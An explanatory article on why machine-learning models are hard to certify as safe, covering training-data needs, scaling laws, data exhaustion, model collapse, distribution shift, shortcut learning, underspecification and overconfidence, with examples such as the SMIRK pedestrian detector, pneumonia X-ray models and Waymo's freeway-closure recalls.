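# Reliability and safety risks from the data needs and opacity of machine-learning models

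## How does a learned model differ from a program that someone wrote?

Machine learning is a way of making software without writing the rules that turn an input into an output. Engineers collect examples, choose a general mathematical form with many adjustable numbers, and have a computer tune those numbers until the outputs fit the examples. The result is called a model, and such models are used to recognise speech, look for tumours in scans, help steer cars and write text. They need very large collections of examples, called training data, which nobody can check in full. People also can't tell from the tuned numbers what a model will do or why, which engineers call opacity. Both problems make it hard to show that a model is safe to rely on.

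*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a pedestrian detector that is part of SMIRK, an emergency-braking system for a simulated car. The simulation includes only a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, so SMIRK is a poor guide to real streets. It is still a convenient example because its developers published the code, the data and the whole argument for its safety, which is rare.

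### Parameters, loss and test data

The detector uses a neural network to turn a camera image of 752 by 480 pixels into a box around any pedestrian, with a confidence score. The network is a long series of simple arithmetic steps arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes the sums on. SMIRK's network has about 7.5 million of these weights, which are the model's parameters, and the largest models have many billions.

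Training starts from parameters that produce worthless outputs. Every training image comes with a label, the correct answer, and a loss function turns the distance between output and label into a single number. For yes-or-no questions a common choice, and SMIRK's, is cross-entropy. If the image does contain a pedestrian and the network gives that a probability p, the loss is −ln p, which comes to 0.11 when p is 0.9 and to 2.3 when p is 0.1. The aim is a low average over all n training examples:

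L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

θ stands for all the parameters, f(xᵢ; θ) for the network's output on image xᵢ, yᵢ for the label and ℓ for the loss on one example. For each small batch of images (eight in SMIRK), the computer uses calculus to find which way a slight change to each parameter would lower the loss. It then changes all the parameters slightly in those directions and repeats with the next batch. The procedure contains no rules about legs, coats or people.

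A low loss on the training images proves little, because a network can fit chance features of those images. Developers therefore hold back some data and measure the network's errors on it. Borg and colleagues trained on three simulated figures, tested on two others during development, and kept three more, including the only child figure, for a final check by engineers who had not helped build the model. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, treat good performance on unseen inputs, or generalisation, as the main thing to establish before anyone uses a model.

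Held-back data give a fair estimate of a model's performance only if they resemble the inputs it meets in use. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, point out that developers usually gather one pool of data and split it. The training and test data therefore resemble each other, but whether they resemble the inputs in use is unknown or assumed. Every SMIRK image shows clear daylight, so a perfect score on those images would not show how well the model works in fog. How often each kind of input occurs is called the data distribution, and a difference in it between training and use is called a distribution shift. Conventional software can also meet conditions that its developers never tested, but an engineer can at least read the code and work out what it will do.

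### Examples in place of a specification

To write a pedestrian detector by hand, a programmer would need a specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. Even the word "pedestrian" is hard to define precisely. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts from the Merriam-Webster definition, "a person going on foot", which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Writing "person" instead would include them, but specifying what a person looks like is harder, since nobody can list the arrangements of 360,960 pixels that show one. Breaking the person down into head, torso and legs does not help much, because the programmer must then specify what a leg looks like under a long coat.

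Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, suspect that such tasks may be impossible in principle to specify completely. Rules seem to capture everyday human categories only in part, and examples have to supply what the rules miss. If so, learning from examples may be the only way to build a pedestrian detector. Partial specifications are still possible. For example, a developer can use the fact that pedestrians are under nine feet tall to throw out some false detections.

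Sources disagree about how well training examples can serve as a specification. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee's study of learned components in physical systems such as vehicles and medical robots, treats the examples as the component's specification, but one that is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* concludes that engineers should hold a dataset to the same standards as any other specification, including completeness and correctness. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) says that a training set "is not an adequate substitute for a specification". That objection seems right, because examples define the correct output only for themselves and leave the cases between them to the training procedure. However, the objection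 doesn't provide a better way to specify things like a pedestrian's appearance to a computer.

Engineers can specify how often the detector must be right. Borg and colleagues required an accuracy of 93% within 80 metres, and no more than 7% of pedestrians missed within 50 metres. These requirements are precise and testable, but what counts as right still depends on the labels.

### What happens to the usual checks

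Another part of SMIRK is ordinary software of the kind safety engineers are used to. A radar tracks objects ahead, and Python code estimates the time to collision, which in the simplest case is the distance divided by the closing speed. If an object is 40 metres away and the gap shrinks by 15 metres each second, the estimate is 2.7 seconds. When the estimate is under four seconds, the system sends the latest camera image to the detector.

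Engineers follow an established routine for code like this. They list what could go wrong, write requirements to prevent it, and break each requirement down until a programmer can implement it. They then trace every low-level requirement to the lines that implement it, which reveals any missing code and any code that serves no requirement. A second person reads the code, and might notice that the division fails when the closing speed is zero. Tests then exercise each branch, here "under four seconds" and "four seconds or more". According to a research report for the US aviation regulator, the FAA, measuring this coverage shows how complete the tests are and helps to rule out unintended functions. If no test reaches a branch, either a test is missing or no requirement calls for that code.

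Tracing is the first step that fails with the detector. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) explain in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* that engineers typically cannot break down the requirements of a task that calls for a neural network into low-level ones, and that the network's code is not comparable to classical code. Nobody can point to the parameters that implement "recognise a pedestrian at 60 metres". Borg and colleagues instead traced their requirements to the data, using a table that links them to conditions such as "images at all distances from 10 to 100 metres". This makes development more disciplined, but nobody can trace the requirements from the data through training into the finished network.

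Code review fails because the model's parameters are millions of decimal numbers, and a reviewer can read every one without learning whether the detector will miss a child.

Branch coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a network has been tested because it is too easy to achieve. The code that runs a network does much the same arithmetic on every image, so one picture of an empty road exercises nearly all of it. The network's ability to tell a pedestrian from a traffic cone depends on the values of its parameters, which branch coverage does not measure.

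Salay and colleagues reviewed the 34 techniques that ISO 26262, the main safety standard for road-vehicle electronics, lists for individual units of software. About 40% don't apply to a learned component, such as a rule against using one variable name for two purposes. The techniques that apply unchanged are mostly those that test software without regard to how it works inside. Salay and colleagues also note that repairs are harder to check in a learned component. A programmer who corrects one line can recheck whatever depends on it, but a developer who adds pictures of wheelchair users to the training data and retrains gets a new network. That network may be very different inside, so evidence about the old one may no longer hold.

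### Testing and proof

Testing a model means running it on chosen inputs and judging the outputs. Its behaviour on all other inputs has to be inferred, and there are very many of them. Even in 256 shades of grey, a camera of SMIRK's resolution can produce about 10^869,000 different images.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated set. For example, the set might be all images that differ from one photograph by at most two shades in any pixel, and the property might be that a detector still finds the pedestrian in each of them. A verifier, the program that searches for such proofs, is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it can determine whether any property it is given holds. A sound but incomplete verifier is still useful because engineers can rely on its proofs, although it sometimes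 gives no answer.

A property can be proved only if someone can state it exactly. That is possible for a property such as "small changes in brightness do not alter the output", but not for "the detector finds every pedestrian", because no one has specified exactly which images show a pedestrian. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) says that a car's perception should ideally pick out all and only the things that matter for control, but finds no clear way to express this in a rigorous language. This is less of a problem for testing, since a person can look at a single image and say whether it shows a pedestrian.

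### Accurate models and safe systems

The best image classifier cited by the National Academies committee gets 97.0% of pictures right on ImageNet, a standard benchmark. The committee compares this with a common baseline for safety-critical systems, an error rate of one in a billion. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is per photograph and engineers usually state the second per hour of operation. The classifier still falls far short when errors are counted per hour, since a detector that looked at ten images a second and erred on 3% of them would make about a thousand errors an hour.

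Most of those errors need not hurt anyone, so a model's accuracy and a system's safety are separate quantities. SMIRK uses its detector only when the radar detects an object less than four seconds away. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one image, it receives another a tenth of a second later. Some of its errors also don't matter for braking. The tests count a detection as false when the predicted box overlaps the true one too little, but a car would be right to brake for a badly drawn box around a real person.

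A detector's misses in successive images are not independent, because whatever hides a person from it in one image, such as an unusual coat or a wheelchair, is still there in the next. If the detector misses 7% of pedestrians in single images, the probability of five misses in a row therefore can't be calculated as 0.07⁵, or about two in a million. An average also doesn't show which people the detector misses. If ten pictures in ten thousand show wheelchair users, a detector that misses all ten can still score 99.9%.

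In SMIRK, the surrounding system compensated for the model's errors. On the development team's test images, the network missed 0.31% of pedestrians within 50 metres, far below the limit of 7%. But it made 0.42 false detections per hundred images within 80 metres, above the limit of 0.1, and cones triggered them twice as often as spheres. Borg and colleagues had placed a second network after the first to reject images unlike the training data, and this reduced the rate to 0.012. It also caused the system to miss 20 more pedestrians among some 58,000 images at close range. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how the harm from sudden braking compares with the harm from not braking, which accuracy scores don't measure.

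The system around a model can also worsen the effects of the model's errors. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Academies, its perception software switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object", which delayed braking. All three labels described something in the road, so a design that slowed for any of them would not have needed the correct label.

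In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), committee member Thomas Dietterich says that machine-learning researchers have generally cared about accuracy in the average case, whereas safety engineers worry about the worst case. George Pappas, who chaired the committee, adds that safety engineers restrict a system's conditions of use until they can vouch for it, while researchers try to build models that work everywhere. The committee wants systems designed on the assumption that their learned parts will make errors, and training data that developers collect deliberately for each situation the system must handle. It does not expect better models alone to close the gap between the two approaches.

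### How the two problems join

SMIRK's data are about as easy to inspect as data can be, because a script generated every image. Anyone can look up that the only object other than a pedestrian in the training images was a cylinder, which appeared in 0.23% of them. But nobody could have worked out from this that the network would mistake cones for people, which was discovered only through testing.

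Large models are even harder to interpret. The National Academies committee found that, as of the end of 2024, the scale of both the data and the model made it virtually impossible to explain an output or trace it to its causes in models with billions of parameters. If people could read the model, they could search it for gaps without reading most of the data, and if they could read all the data and knew how training on it shapes the model, they would have less need to look inside. Because they can do neither, they rely on test results, but the test images usually come from the same pool as the training images. If that pool contains no wheelchair users, the network never trains on one, the test score does not drop, and no one can find the omission by inspecting the parameters.

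## Why do models need so much data, and why does more data not cover everything?

More data usually makes a model better, and researchers can often predict by how much. But each further gain requires far more data than the last, and the gains are in average performance. Even a very large dataset can contain almost no examples of a rare situation, so collecting more data may not fix a detector that misses wheelchair users because its training data contain none.

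### How error falls as data grow

For many tasks, the error of a well-tuned model falls roughly as a power of the number of training examples, D:

error ≈ c · D^(−a)

Here c is a constant that depends on the task and the model, and the exponent a sets how quickly the error falls as data is added. Dividing the error by k takes k^(1/a) times as much data. If a is 0.25, halving the error takes 2⁴ = 16 times as much data. If a is 0.1, it takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much, and halving the error again multiplies the data by another 1,024, to about a million times the original amount.

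Hestness, Narang and colleagues measured these exponents at the Chinese technology company Baidu in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained models on larger and larger random portions of the same dataset and looked for the best model size for each, using about 50 years of processor time. The last column below is calculated from their exponents.

| Task | Error measure | Exponent a | Data needed to halve the error |
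|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Share of pictures labelled wrongly | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | Share of characters wrong | 0.299 | 10 times |
| German-to-English translation | Share of word pieces wrong | 0.128 | 225 times |
| Predicting the next character | Cross-entropy loss | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | Cross-entropy loss | 0.066 | 39,000 times |

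Earlier theory had led researchers to expect an exponent of 0.5 or 1. For example, the error in estimating how often a bent coin lands heads shrinks with an exponent of 0.5, so four times as many tosses halve it. Hestness and colleagues found that better network designs lowered the whole error curve but left its slope almost unchanged. A better design reduces the amount of data needed to reach a given error, but halving that error still takes about the same multiple of data.

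The power law doesn't hold for all dataset sizes. With fewer than about 25 pictures per category, the image classifiers did no better than guessing. Some error also remains however much data a developer adds, because some labels are wrong and some things, such as the next word of a book, can't always be predicted.

Even without such a floor, the power law means that very low error rates require far more data. At the exponent for image classification, cutting the error tenfold takes about 1,700 times the data, and cutting it a thousandfold takes about five billion times. A developer who needs a safety-critical error rate can't expect to reach it just by collecting more pictures of the same kind.

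Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, attribute the small exponents for text to the faintness of long-range patterns. A word helps more in predicting the next few words than in predicting words a paragraph later. A model can use a pattern only if it stands out from the random noise in the training text, and this noise shrinks with the square root of the amount of text. In TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, the link between two words weakens with the distance between them to the power of 0.88. Detecting patterns at twice the distance takes 2^(2 × 0.88), or about 3.4 times, as much text. The avoidable part of the loss falls with distance to the power of 0.325, so using 3.4 times as much text removes just 20% of it.

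Together, the two measurements predict an exponent of 0.325 / (2 × 0.88) = 0.185, which matched the models that Cagnetta and colleagues trained. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141, which also agreed with experiment. The models had only enough training data to use a few dozen words of context, so it is unclear whether the explanation also holds for the largest models.

Exponents vary even more for other kinds of data. In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) studied tables of records such as flights and bank transactions, and fitted exponents from 0.006 to 0.34 after allowing for an error floor. At an exponent of 0.006, more records of the same kind are practically useless.

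### How much data current models use

A larger dataset helps only if the model has enough parameters to learn from it, and increasing either one makes training take more computation. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind worked out how to divide a fixed amount of computation between the two. For language models, they recommended about 20 training tokens per parameter, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3, published two years earlier, had only about two training tokens per parameter. Researchers still use the rule for experiments. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), for example, describes a model with a billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens.

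The rule gives the best model for a given training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Small models are cheaper to run, so developers now train them on much more data than the rule recommends. According to *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), modern language models are often trained on ten times the Chinchilla amount or more. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Institute of Foundation Models on a family of fully open models, describes an extreme case in which a model with 3.7 billion parameters was trained on 22 trillion tokens, or about 5,800 per parameter. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 33 trillion tokens. That is close to 20 for each of its 1.6 trillion parameters, but the model uses only 49 billion parameters to process each token, so the ratio is about 670 tokens per active parameter.

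People learn language from much less data than models do. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that the average college-age person has experienced about 350 million words. The K2-Horizon corpus has some 60,000 times as many tokens. The comparison is rough, since people hear words in a setting that helps explain them, while a language model gets only the text. It still suggests that the need for trillions of tokens comes from current training methods rather than from language itself.

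### The long tail

The power law describes average error, so a model can follow the curve closely and still do badly at a particular task. This happened briefly during the training of *K2-Horizon*'s 3.7-billion-parameter model. At one checkpoint, its score on a broad knowledge test dropped by about 28 percentage points and its score on school mathematics by about 15. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint. The training loss showed no matching jump, so the loss curve alone would have given the developers no reason to look for a problem.

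The same problem persists for rare situations, even in large datasets. Suppose a carmaker has a billion road images, and one in ten million shows a person crawling across the road. The dataset then has about 100 examples of this event, spread over different kinds of light, weather, distance and viewing angle. Three kinds of light, four of weather, five distances and four angles make 240 combinations, so the average is less than one example for each. If all combinations were equally likely, about two thirds would have no example. In practice, some are much rarer than others, so even more have none.

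A kind of event that appears in only one of every 10 million of a carmaker's images has little effect on a model's average accuracy. But if there are 100,000 kinds of event this rare, one image in a hundred shows one of them. Engineers call these individually rare but collectively common situations the long tail. Another billion ordinary images would add only 100 examples of each kind. For an event ten times rarer, the carmaker would need ten times as many images to get the same number of examples.

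A long tail could produce the power law. Suppose a model handles a kind of situation correctly only after seeing it a certain number of times. Suppose also that, when the kinds are ranked from most to least common, their frequency is proportional to rank to the power of −4/3. With 16 times the data, the model learns 8 times as many kinds. The kinds it hasn't learned then make up half as large a share of its inputs as before, so its error halves. This is the power law with a = 0.25. Michaud and colleagues proposed an explanation of this type in 2023. Cagnetta and colleagues note that other researchers have found power laws in artificial data without a long tail, so this isn't the only possible explanation.

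The count of 240 combinations probably overstates the problem, because a model doesn't learn each combination separately. If it has seen crawling people by day and many other things by night, it may recognise a crawling person at night without having seen one. Developers can't assume this without testing the model on images of people crawling at night, which are just as rare for testing as for training.

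### Running out of text

Language-model developers have met the need for data mostly by collecting more text from the internet. The research institute Epoch AI finds that language datasets have grown by a factor of 3.7 a year, which can't continue for long with text written by people. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* estimates the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, excluding poor-quality text and allowing for repeated training on the same text. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), who made the estimate, expected developers to be using the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, or sooner if they trained models on far more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

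A dataset of 33 trillion tokens that grew by a factor of 3.7 each year would reach 300 trillion in about 20 months. Published datasets have recently grown more slowly. Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens for a Qwen3 model in April 2025, slightly more than DeepSeek used for its 2026 model. One reason for the slower growth may be that developers now put more effort into choosing and rewriting text than into finding more of it.

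Developers also use models to generate training text, called synthetic data, which can fill gaps as well as add volume. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the South Korean company SKT used stronger open models as well as its own to write new training text for its language model A.X K2. In *K2-Horizon*, about 10 trillion of the 22 trillion tokens are synthetic. The developers wanted examples of things people seldom write down, such as each step of the reasoning behind an answer, so they generated reasoning for 250 million mathematics problems.

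A model trained on another model's output may also learn that model's errors. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues trained a language model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a new dataset, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process several times. Each new model tended to predict real text less accurately than the one before. The researchers called this decline model collapse and found that rare content disappears first.

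Sampling alone can remove rare events from a dataset. If a dataset would contain one example of an event on average, there is a 37% chance that it contains none. A model that learned only by counting would then never generate the event, so later models trained only on its output couldn't learn it either. Common events don't vanish like this, so the output can look normal for some time while rare events are disappearing from it.

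The experiment was a harsh test because each new dataset replaced the old one. Shumailov and colleagues saw only minor degradation in a variant that kept 10% of the original text at every step. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) kept all the real data and added each generation's output to it. They proved that, for a simple linear model, the error grows without limit if new data replace the old, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its initial value if the data accumulate. They also found no collapse in experiments with language and image models when the data accumulated.

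The K2-Horizon models are consistent with this reply. More than half of their corpus is not synthetic. The largest model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, including synthetic text, and it matches or beats strong open models of its size on many tests. Model collapse is therefore a weak argument against synthetic data when developers keep the real data and check what they add. Coverage is still limited, because keeping the real data preserves its rare cases but doesn't add new ones.

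### Learning from a few examples

The strongest evidence against the need for huge datasets is that a model with broad training can learn a new task from very few examples. Developers first train the model on a large general dataset (pretraining). A user can then put a few worked examples in the model's input, and the model learns the task without any change to its parameters. Brown and colleagues showed this for GPT-3 in 2020. With 32 examples per task, it scored 71.8 on a set of language-understanding tests, while an older, smaller model trained on the full datasets for those tasks scored 69.0. This suggests that 100 images of people crawling may be enough for a carmaker whose model can already recognize people, roads and darkness.

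Pretraining still requires a lot of data, but the same data serves many tasks. GPT-3, for example, had trained on hundreds of billions of tokens before users gave it examples of a new task. Someone must also know that the new task exists and supply those examples, which is easy for translation but impossible for a hazard nobody has thought of.

A few examples may also not outweigh a large amount of older data, as Rubachev and colleagues found with eight prediction tasks, each with up to about ten million training records. In one task, models learned to predict flight delays from flights between 2016 and 2022 and were tested on flights from 2024. Records from 2023, which were more like the test data, were also available. Across the tasks, more old records usually improved predictions for the new conditions too. But on several tasks, beyond roughly a million records, networks tuned on old data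 kept improving on old conditions while getting worse on new ones.

Tuning the networks on the newer records mostly prevented this. Pretrained models that take the records as examples in their input also made better predictions when the researchers included the newer ones, but under the stronger shifts their predictions still got worse as the number of old records grew. So adding a few relevant examples to many less relevant ones is not always the best way to use them.

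### Simulating rare cases

Developers can use simulation to produce many examples of rare events. They can generate 100,000 images of a person crawling across a road, in varied light and weather, without endangering anyone. The National Academies committee lists simulation and generative models as sources of training data, and notes that collecting data safely may require realistic simulators or special test ranges. Simulation may be the only practical source of enough examples of known hazards that are dangerous to stage.

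Simulation can't supply events that its developers haven't imagined. The National Academies committee calls this a key challenge for systems that operate in open worlds, where it is hard to anticipate how something new might appear. For example, SMIRK's developers could have added cones to the training images with almost no extra effort if they had foreseen the network's trouble with them.

Simulated images also differ from real ones in ways that can affect a network even if a person wouldn't notice them. Many examples don't help much if they are all alike. The National Academies committee describes a racing drone whose controller learned by trial and error. The drone beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but after a small change to the track, human champions easily beat it.

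### Why safety-critical fields have few public datasets

Public datasets such as ImageNet let many research groups work on the same problem and compare results. The National Academies committee found that few exist for safety-critical systems, and that they cover very few applications. Part of the reason is that the most useful examples are accidents and near misses, which are rare and which nobody wants to cause for the sake of data. Text accumulates online without being collected for training, but recordings of surgery or aircraft faults usually require someone to pay for instruments, vehicles and expert labels. A company that has paid for such recordings has little reason to share them with competitors.

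Medical data are also private. Hospitals can partly get around this through federated learning, in which each hospital trains a model on its own patients' data and shares the model instead of the data. The National Academies committee gives the example of hospitals combining their brain-tumour models this way. The combined model learns from more patients, but the method doesn't produce a dataset that outside researchers can inspect or use for tests.

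Even a large public dataset from one hospital might not be enough for another, since models trained on images from certain MRI scanners lose accuracy on images from other machines. The National Academies committee wants new public datasets to be divided into scenarios, with an estimate of how severe the harm could be in each. Researchers would then try to keep the risk, the probability of harm multiplied by its severity, below a set limit across a range of possible mixes of scenarios. Under this standard, a driving model couldn't make up for failures in a rare but deadly scenario by doing slightly better on ordinary roads.

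## What does a model do where its data are thin or misleading?

A neural network returns an answer for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. SMIRK's detector, on its own, would still produce scores for a photograph of fog or of a kitchen. Three mechanisms can make such answers wrong. In distribution shift, the inputs in use differ from those in training. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in the world, as when a model relies on the make of a hospital's scanner instead of signs of disease. Underspecification means that many models score alike on the test set but behave differently in use, so which one a developer gets is a matter of chance.

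### Distribution shift

Even a change in how often familiar situations occur can raise a model's error rate. Suppose a detector errs on 1% of clear images and 30% of foggy ones. If one test image in a thousand shows fog, its error rate on the test set is 1.03%. In a valley where a fifth of the images show fog, its overall error rate is 6.8%.

A developer who knows the error in each condition can work this out in advance, but not when a condition is missing from the data, because nobody has measured the error there and training never adjusted the parameters to reduce it. The model's output there is a by-product of fitting other inputs. It may still be right if the features that worked elsewhere also work in that condition.

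A system that chooses actions can also fail outside its training data, as the racing drone did when it lost to human champions after its track changed. According to the National Academies committee, what the drone had learned from its own practice flights did not carry over to the new track, and researchers have seen similar results in car-racing games. The committee gives no lap times for the altered track, so the example does not show how much the drone's performance fell.

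Shift can be especially harmful to a controller because its mistakes affect its next inputs. If a gate has moved, the drone may reach it at an unfamiliar angle and steer slightly wrongly, which puts it in a position even less like those in its training data. A network that sorts photographs doesn't have this problem, since an error on one photograph doesn't change the next one.

### Shortcuts

A model can also fail because of a pattern that is common in its training data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays and tested them on images from other hospitals. They had 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a hospital network in Indiana. No NIH or Mount Sinai patient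 appeared in both the training and the test data, and they used the Indiana images only for testing.

The table shows each network's AUC, the probability that it gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training data | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
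| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at one hospital did worse at the other, as expected from distribution shift. The Indiana figures are less certain because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

The network trained on X-rays from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on a test set that mixed the two, far above its score at either one alone. The likely explanation is that 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. In the combined data, about 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without came from the NIH. Given pairs of X-rays, one with pneumonia and one without, a model could therefore rank most of them correctly just by putting Mount Sinai's images first. Zech and colleagues found that ranking by hospital alone has an AUC of 0.861.

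A network can easily recognise which hospital an image came from, partly from details such as the marker that distinguishes left from right. Zech and colleagues trained a network to do this, and it identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images.

A model can also lower its training loss by using the hospital to predict pneumonia. The odds of pneumonia were about 0.52 to 1 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 to 1 at the NIH. If the disease looks the same at both, the odds that a given shadow on the lung is pneumonia are about 43 times higher at Mount Sinai. A doctor who knew the local rates would make the same adjustment. But the adjustment doesn't help to decide which of Mount Sinai's patients are ill, and it has no clear meaning at a third hospital.

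Zech and colleagues tested whether networks learn this shortcut by assembling groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of every group, but its rate at each hospital varied from group to group. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on a test set drawn from both hospitals. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network's score on the mixed test set rose, but its score in Indiana did not. This is strong evidence for the shortcut, because the researchers changed only the rates. In the original data, other differences between the hospitals may also have contributed.

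A network that relies on the shortcut scores higher on a test set from the same hospitals, so a developer who compared only test scores would choose it. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) cite a similar case in skin-cancer diagnosis, in which a network relied on surgical ink that doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous.

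### Underspecification

A model that uses a shortcut scores higher on the test than one that doesn't. D'Amour and colleagues studied different cases, in which a sound model would score just as well as an unsound one, so neither the training data nor the test set favours the sound model.

Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns: β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D, the number of days that person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and the case counts determine only this difference. The rate is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2, so both versions fit the early counts equally well. But at the peak, the first version has about 30% of the population infected at once and the second about 4.5%. Which version a fitting program returns depends on its starting values.

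Neural networks have millions of parameters, so they can fit the same data in many ways. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines chance choices such as the starting parameters. Their accuracy on ImageNet's usual test set was almost identical, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points.

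The researchers then ran stress tests, which check a model on inputs chosen to reveal a particular weakness. On heavily pixelated versions of the same test images, average accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, over 20 times as large as on the original images. The range within two standard deviations of the average was about 15% to 25%. A copy's score on the ordinary test set gave little indication of its score on the pixelated one.

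All 50 copies did badly on pixelated images because of distribution shift. Underspecification explains only the differences between them, since the random seed affected how badly each one did.

A test set from the same source as the training data can't distinguish such models, however large it is. The test score estimates average error over the data distribution, and very rare inputs barely affect that average. Suppose one image in 100,000 is heavily pixelated, and one network gets all of these right while another gets them all wrong. If the networks are otherwise equal, their accuracies differ by 0.001 percentage points. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, so there is a 61% chance that it contains no such image. A test set a thousand times larger would almost certainly contain some, but the accuracies would still differ by only 0.001 points, too little to influence a developer's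 choice.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, changing only the random starting values in the last stage of training. The versions' AUCs varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Only 287 images came from that camera type, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample was unlikely to explain the difference.

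A developer who knows what to test can address underspecification without necessarily lowering the ordinary test score, for example by choosing the version that works best with the new camera. Removing a shortcut usually lowers that score.

### Waymo's freeway closures

Outsiders can find it hard to tell which of these mechanisms, if any, caused a failure on the road. In 2026, driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving, and by June 29 it had updated the software on all its cars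 capable of driverless operation.

Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that at least eight similar events followed the update, between October 1 and November 6. Wilkins writes that Waymo changed the software again on November 6 and that three more cars entered closed lanes a few days later. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates what appears to be the same event to November 5, before that change. On November 11, California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo then paused freeway rides in every city. Waymo said the November 5 event involved no collisions or injuries. It later recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

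In its July filing with NHTSA, Waymo says its software may have failed to recognise the construction zones, put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or both. The field for the cause is blank, and the filing does not mention training data.

If the cars failed to recognise the zones, the cause may have been a lack of similar training examples, a learned shortcut or an ordinary programming error. If they recognised the cones and drove between them to avoid something else, more pictures of cones would not have helped. Waymo's June remedy addressed both possibilities by improving recognition of construction zones, giving them higher priority and making cars slow down when they might be in one. The company also changed its operations to identify planned closures better. Because it made these changes together, later events don't show which explanation was right.

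### Why models are confident when they are wrong

A system could handle unfamiliar inputs more safely if the model's confidence dropped whenever it was likely to be wrong. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this. A yes-or-no classifier usually calculates a score z and converts it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

With cross-entropy loss, a larger score keeps lowering the loss even after the answer is right. For an image of a pedestrian, raising the score z from 3 to 6 raises the probability p from 95% to 99.8% and cuts the loss from 0.049 to 0.0025. The loss includes no term for images unlike the training data, so training doesn't make the network less certain about them.

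A model's confidence can even rise as inputs become less like its training data. Suppose a simple detector measures how tall and narrow an object is and sets its score, z, to three times that measurement. Pedestrians in the training data measure about 1 and other objects about −1, so a typical pedestrian gets a 95% probability of being a pedestrian. A lamp post that measures 3 gets 99.99%. The lamp post is further from the training examples than any pedestrian, but it gets a higher probability because the score reflects distance from the boundary between the two answers.

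Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that, for a common type of neural network, multiplying almost any input by larger and larger numbers brings the network's confidence in some answer close to 100%. The theorem doesn't cover every unfamiliar photograph, because real cameras limit how large pixel values can get. But it does show that these networks don't naturally become less confident on inputs far from their training data.

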